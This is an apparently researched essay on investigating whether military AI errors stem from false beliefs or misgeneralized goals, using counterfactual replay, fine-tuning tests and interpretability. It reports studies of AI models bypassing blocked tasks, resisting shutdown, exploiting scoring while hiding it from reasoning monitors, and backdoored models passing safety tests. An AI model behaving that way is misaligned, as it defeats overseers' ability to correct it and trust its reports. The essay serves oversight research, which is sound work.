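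Comparing total civilian deaths before and after an army adopts AI is a useful but limited check on the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. If precision improves greatly and nothing else changes, the total should fall, but it also depends on how many strikes the army carries out. Suppose 20 strikes kill 10 civilians in the year before AI is adopted, and 40 strikes kill 16 in the year after. Deaths have risen by 60%, although deaths per strike have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4. AI may have caused the increase by finding more targets, even if it made no recognition errors.

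Dividing casualty counts by the number of strikes would help, but rules of engagement, enemy tactics and the quality of casualty reporting may all change at the same time. The next step would be to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, but outsiders can't do this because the number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified.

Comparing Maven-assisted strikes with similar strikes without it would show whether AI made strikes more harmful, but not why. If the assisted strikes killed twice as many civilians, the algorithms might have mistaken civilians for fighters, commanders might have trusted correct detections too much, the system might have learned the wrong goal, or a database might have been out of date.

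The same study describes a strike in 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. According to a survivor named Barakat, the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm.

If that account is right, the algorithm may have worked correctly, since there was a vehicle. The fatal mistake would then have been the judgment that its occupants were a threat, and Shabibi does not report that Maven made that judgment. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, so the facts about the target also remain in dispute.

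### Whether any case shows a wrong goal

None of these incidents is an established case of goal misgeneralization. It is an unlikely explanation for the Tornado shootdown, because investigators could read the rules that Patriot had followed.

Investigators with access to Maven might be able to settle the question for Minab. They would need to know what information about the school reached the software, whether the software could use it, and what the software had been built to do. To settle it for Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine would need to confirm that the software it recovered matches the software on the drone that killed the three people. It would also need to know what the Russian developers and operators had intended, which the code shows only in part. Even an accurate count of civilian deaths in Somalia could not have shown a wrong goal.

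The lack of a confirmed case of goal misgeneralization in combat is weak evidence that it is rare there. The most complete public inquiries concern Patriot, which followed written criteria, and the Gettysburg, where a captain decided to fire, so a learned goal was unlikely to explain either incident. In incidents where a learned system may have chosen or recommended the target, the records needed to establish the cause are secret, divided between enemies or destroyed.

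## Re-running an error and examining the system

Unlike a battlefield observer, the army that owns the air-defense battery may still have the software that was running when it fired and a record of what its sensors received. Its investigators can run the software on that recording as often as they like without risking another pilot. They can also change one feature of the recording and see whether the system's response changes, which is called *counterfactual replay*. The permeable wall in CoinRun was a test of the same kind.

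### Changing one feature of the scene

The table gives the predicted results of five replays for each of three possible causes of the shoot-down: crossed radar tracks, a false belief or a proxy goal. "Hit" and "spared" refer to the friendly aircraft or, in the last row, to the hostile aircraft that takes its place.

| Change to the recording | Crossed tracks | False belief | Proxy goal | Separates false belief from proxy goal? |
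|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hit | Hit | Hit | No |
| Remove the hostile aircraft whose track crossed | Spared | Hit | Hit | No |
| Restore the friendly aircraft's transponder reply | Hit | Spared | Spared | No |
| Add a clear data-link report that the aircraft is friendly | Hit | Spared, if the system can use the report | Hit | Only if the system can use the report |
| Substitute a hostile aircraft that sends the friendly reply | Hit | Spared | Spared | No |

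The first test most people would think of is probably re-running the error with the transponder's reply restored. This can show that the broken transponder mattered, but not whether the system had a false belief or a proxy goal. Replacing the aircraft with a hostile one that sends a copied code doesn't distinguish between the two either.

Even the data-link test can mislead if the report is too weak. Suppose the system estimates a 0.95 probability that a silent aircraft is hostile (odds of 19 to 1) and fires whenever "hostile" is more likely than "friendly". Each independent report that the aircraft is friendly divides the odds by 5. After one report the odds are 3.8 to 1, so the system still fires, and an investigator who stopped there would wrongly suspect a proxy goal. After two reports the odds are 0.76 to 1, and it holds fire. A system with the proxy goal of targeting silent aircraft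 would still fire, however many reports arrived.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a similar graded test on a language model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The model had to save a small change to a software library, but existing errors in the library blocked it. In 13% of runs, it disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the block instead of fixing the errors. Workarounds became steadily less common as the researchers reduced the number of errors, which suggests that the model was avoiding work. The researchers also described the same situation in the third person and asked the model what should be done. If the model had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have answered that the errors could stay, but it never did.

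Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause when several are present. *Why did my model do that* reports an experiment in which another model, Kimi K2.5, had to improve a funding pitch and discovered that the company's main client used its product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethical content, and to about 3% only when they removed several reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden had some effect, but only after the stronger reasons were removed.

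The battery could have the same problem. Suppose it fires at any aircraft that is silent or approaches from the east, and the friendly aircraft did both. Restoring the reply alone doesn't prevent the shot, and neither does changing only the direction. An investigator who tried only these two edits might conclude that neither feature mattered.

It can also be hard to know what an edit changes. A restored transponder reply might give the tracking software a more exact position, which would keep the two tracks from crossing. The friendly aircraft would then be spared under all three explanations, and the investigator might blame identification for a tracking fault.

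If the system's response varies between runs, each edit has to be tested many times. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such investigations for language models, with 5 to 15 edits per behavior and 30 responses per edit. Thirty runs are enough to detect only large effects. If the true rate of a behavior is 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so an apparent drop from 50% to 40% could easily be chance.

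### Confused instructions or an unintended goal

For a planning tool built on a language model, the feature to change may be the wording of its orders. Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed the wording of a model's instructions in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, after the research group Palisade had found models sabotaging a shutdown script. The model had to solve a series of math problems. When it requested the third one, it learned that its next request would shut down the machine, before it had submitted any answers.

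| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it requested the next problem at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The 7% is the share of runs in which the model complied with the shutdown without doing anything else first. The researchers counted any other action as noncompliance, even looking at a file first, so the model did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%.

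They concluded that conflicting instructions explained the behavior better than a drive to survive did. As a check, they kept the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model submitted its answers. The model then complied every time, although a model that valued its survival would have had just as much reason to resist.

The experiment is less useful for distinguishing confusion from an unintended goal of finishing the task at any cost. One commenter objected that today's models are strongly influenced by explicit instructions, so a clear order may override an unwanted line of reasoning without removing it. The commenter also expected such an order to prevent only the behavior it mentions.

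Other tests found that clearer instructions helped less. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not always end it. Palisade's wording worked less well than the DeepMind team's own when the team tried it in its setup. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

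Suppose a planning tool recommends striking a school, and stops when an officer orders it never to recommend schools. It may have misinterpreted its earlier orders, or it may have a goal that explicit orders can override. A more informative replay would give it a general order, such as to put protecting civilians ahead of completing the target list, and then present a clinic as a possible target. If the tool had only misinterpreted its priorities, it should leave out the clinic too.

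### Tuning a copy of the system

To apply the brief-tuning definition from Shah and colleagues as a practical test, engineers need a baseline for the battery. They could train a copy of its software and an untrained network of the same design on simulated encounters with friendly aircraft that are silent but identifiable from flight paths or data-link reports. If the copy learns to spare these aircraft after 50 encounters and the untrained network needs 5,000, the copy clearly had a head start.

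However, the copy's head start may not include the ability to recognize a friendly flight path, which it might have learned during those 50 encounters. The copy could already read radar data and follow an aircraft, while the untrained network had to learn both. Teaching a second copy a distinction that the original trials could not have taught, such as sparing aircraft that fly an arbitrary pattern, would help test this. If that also takes about 50 encounters, the system simply learns new distinctions quickly.

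The simulator may also contain cues the engineers did not intend. If every simulated friendly aircraft flies at the same altitude, the copy can learn to identify friendly aircraft by altitude instead of by the intended cues. Engineers can test for this by removing the intended cues, which are the flight-path differences and data-link reports. If the copy can still tell friend from enemy, it must be using an unintended cue.

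Even if tuning clearly succeeds, the false belief remains a possible explanation, because tuning can correct false beliefs too. Failure is also inconclusive, since the engineers may have used too few examples or a poor training method.

Tuning also changes the system under investigation, sometimes more than its users would expect. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately built language models that passed standard tests of safety and honesty but that answered harmful requests and lied after a single training step on harmless data. A weapon system that wasn't built this way is unlikely to be so unstable, but engineers should still keep an unmodified copy and use it for the replays.

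### Looking inside the system

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent. In principle, they could check whether the battery's network represented the aircraft as friendly when the battery fired. If it did, that would count against the explanation that the system had a false belief about the aircraft.

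Karvonen and colleagues tested how much such tools help explain behavior. They gave an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main experiments, a transcript of another model's behavior and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behavior. They had already run the edits, so they knew the answers. Some of the predictors could also use one of three tools that read the other model's activations. None of the tools made predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone, across two target models and three families of predictor.

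The tools usually identified both the behavior and the feature of the prompt that might have caused it, but almost never indicated that the feature caused the behavior. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes, so the tools may be more useful for behaviors such as deliberate concealment. Karvonen and colleagues still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence".

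If examining the system suggests that the battery "believed" the aircraft was hostile, this points to a false belief as the cause of the error only if the battery would have held fire without that belief. A system with the proxy goal might also represent silent aircraft as hostile, because silence and hostility always went together in its trials, but not use that representation when deciding whether to fire.

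An investigator could test this by changing the activations directly. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), at OpenAI, compared a language model before and after harmful training, identified the internal features that differed most, and strengthened or weakened them to measure their effect on its behavior. If engineers can find a feature in the battery's network that represents "friendly", they could strengthen it and replay the scene. A system with a false belief should hold fire, while one with the proxy goal should still shoot. Unlike the data-link test, this doesn't require a system that can use a new report. But the network may have no such feature, and a crude change might prevent firing just by disrupting the network.

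The same comparison could show what changed after a wartime update, provided the army kept the earlier version.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is more skeptical of matching internal features to everyday categories such as belief. It argues that current methods are too fragile and should be combined with severe tests of behavior in many settings. That seems right for a weapon. An internal reading can suggest which replay to run, but engineers should not clear or condemn a system on the reading alone.

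Audits that use several kinds of evidence also miss a lot. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, an AI agent tried to identify models deliberately trained to do harm. It could inspect the training data, question the models and run benchmarks, but it did not read activations. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, its best combination of tools detected 56.2% of the harmful models. It detected 1.4% when it only questioned the models and 23.1% when it only inspected the training data. Adding tools sometimes made the results worse.

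If an audit of the battery were equally accurate, and an investigator began with a 10% probability that the battery had a wrong goal, an alarm would raise that probability to about 86%. No alarm would lower it only to about 5%. An audit of a real weapon could well be less accurate, because when a goal misgeneralizes by accident, the training data contains no malicious examples to find.

### What written reasoning adds

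Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. In the shutdown experiment, this reasoning gave the researchers an explanation they might not have thought of. In a third of the runs in which Gemini received no advance warning and did not comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle. Gemini failed to comply less often when it was warned, but 89% of those failures included the same reasoning. A planning tool's reasoning might similarly show that it treated a real target list as an exercise.

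A model's stated reasons for its actions can still be wrong. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons for disclosing the surveillance, but the ethical concerns with the largest effect were not the ones it mentioned most often.

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to exploiting the scoring became 61% less common in the reasoning during the run, while signs of exploitation in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cases in which the model exploited the scoring without mentioning it rose from 11.2% at the start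 of the run to 36.4% at the end.

This run was small and was not used to train any released model. In a comparable run where the scorer had no access to the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the original run.

A military developer could make the same mistake. If graders marked down plans whose reasoning expressed doubt about a target, the tool might learn to stop expressing doubt while still recommending the same targets. An investigator would then find only confident reasoning. A model may also hide its reasoning without such training. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's report, says that Argon's reasoning is readable by default but that the model can often evade monitoring of it when motivated to.

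*Model Incrimination* therefore uses written reasoning only to suggest explanations, which it then tests by changing the model's environment. Since nobody knows the true cause of the behavior, it relies on agreement between independent tests.

A stricter check would be to try the methods on systems whose flaws are known. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors that it does not disclose when asked. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a closer comparison, using two models that do the same wrong thing for different reasons. In its example, one model is secretly tasked with sending money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. The other is only trying to repay the friend, but the researchers have changed the address everywhere it appears. A reliable method should attribute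 the first model's action to a hidden goal and the second's to a mistake. For air defense, the pair would be one system with a false belief about silent aircraft and one trained to target them.

These investigations mostly test whether a model knew it was acting against its user's wishes. The battery may not represent anyone's wishes, so finding that it did not knowingly disobey would not show that it had the intended goal.

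None of this helps with a network that turns radar data directly into a decision to fire, because it writes no reasoning.

### What investigators must have saved

According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, re-running a language-model agent's error requires at least the full message history and a copy of the files the agent was working with. These may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, which may give different answers later. The post suggests having another language model simulate the missing answers, but a simulated intelligence database could easily omit the outdated entry that caused the error.

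The battery's investigators need the exact version of the system that fired, including its settings, and the raw sensor data. Many systems might store only the finished tracks to save space, but a finished track already contains any mistake the tracking software made. Replaying it would test the decision to fire but would not show how two tracks came to cross.

A recording also stops being accurate once the replayed system acts differently than it did originally. If the battery holds fire in the replay, the log has no data on where the friendly aircraft would have flown next, because in reality a missile hit it. From that point, a simulator has to supply the radar returns. This may not matter much for a single decision to fire, but if the battery tracks several aircraft over some minutes, errors in the simulator could determine the result.

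The replays may be quick, since fifteen edits with 30 runs each come to 450 runs. Getting access could take longer, because a contractor may hold the training records and the army may classify the sensor data. Ukrainian experts who read the code recovered in Zaporizhzhia had the software, but the training records were in Russia.

### What official rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. According to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), it requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also calls for realistic testing and for retesting after a system changes. In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered an update to the directive to account for AI's new capabilities. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*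 (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system that skillfully pursued the wrong goal could seem reliable and robust in any test where that goal and the intended one led to the same behavior.

A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, comes closer to requiring the records needed to re-run an error. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. But the instruction covers AI that helps people write software, and it does not require a weapon in the field to keep its sensor data.

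Rules on repeat testing have loosened for some air defenses. According to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on September 28 to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons and issued a corrected copy in November. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless "a material change creates new risk". Officials are also to grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk.

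Troops without a working defense may die while they wait for paperwork, which is a good argument for speed. But someone has to decide what counts as a material change. Retraining a recognizer overnight on new images may look like routine maintenance, although it can change which aircraft the system targets. A new enemy tactic doesn't change the system, but it may be the first situation in which a proxy goal and the intended goal lead to different behavior.

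NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI include traceability and testing throughout a system's life, but they are too general for a battery's crew to know what to save. A more useful rule would require the crew to copy the software before every update and keep the raw sensor data from every engagement and every silent aircraft the battery let pass.
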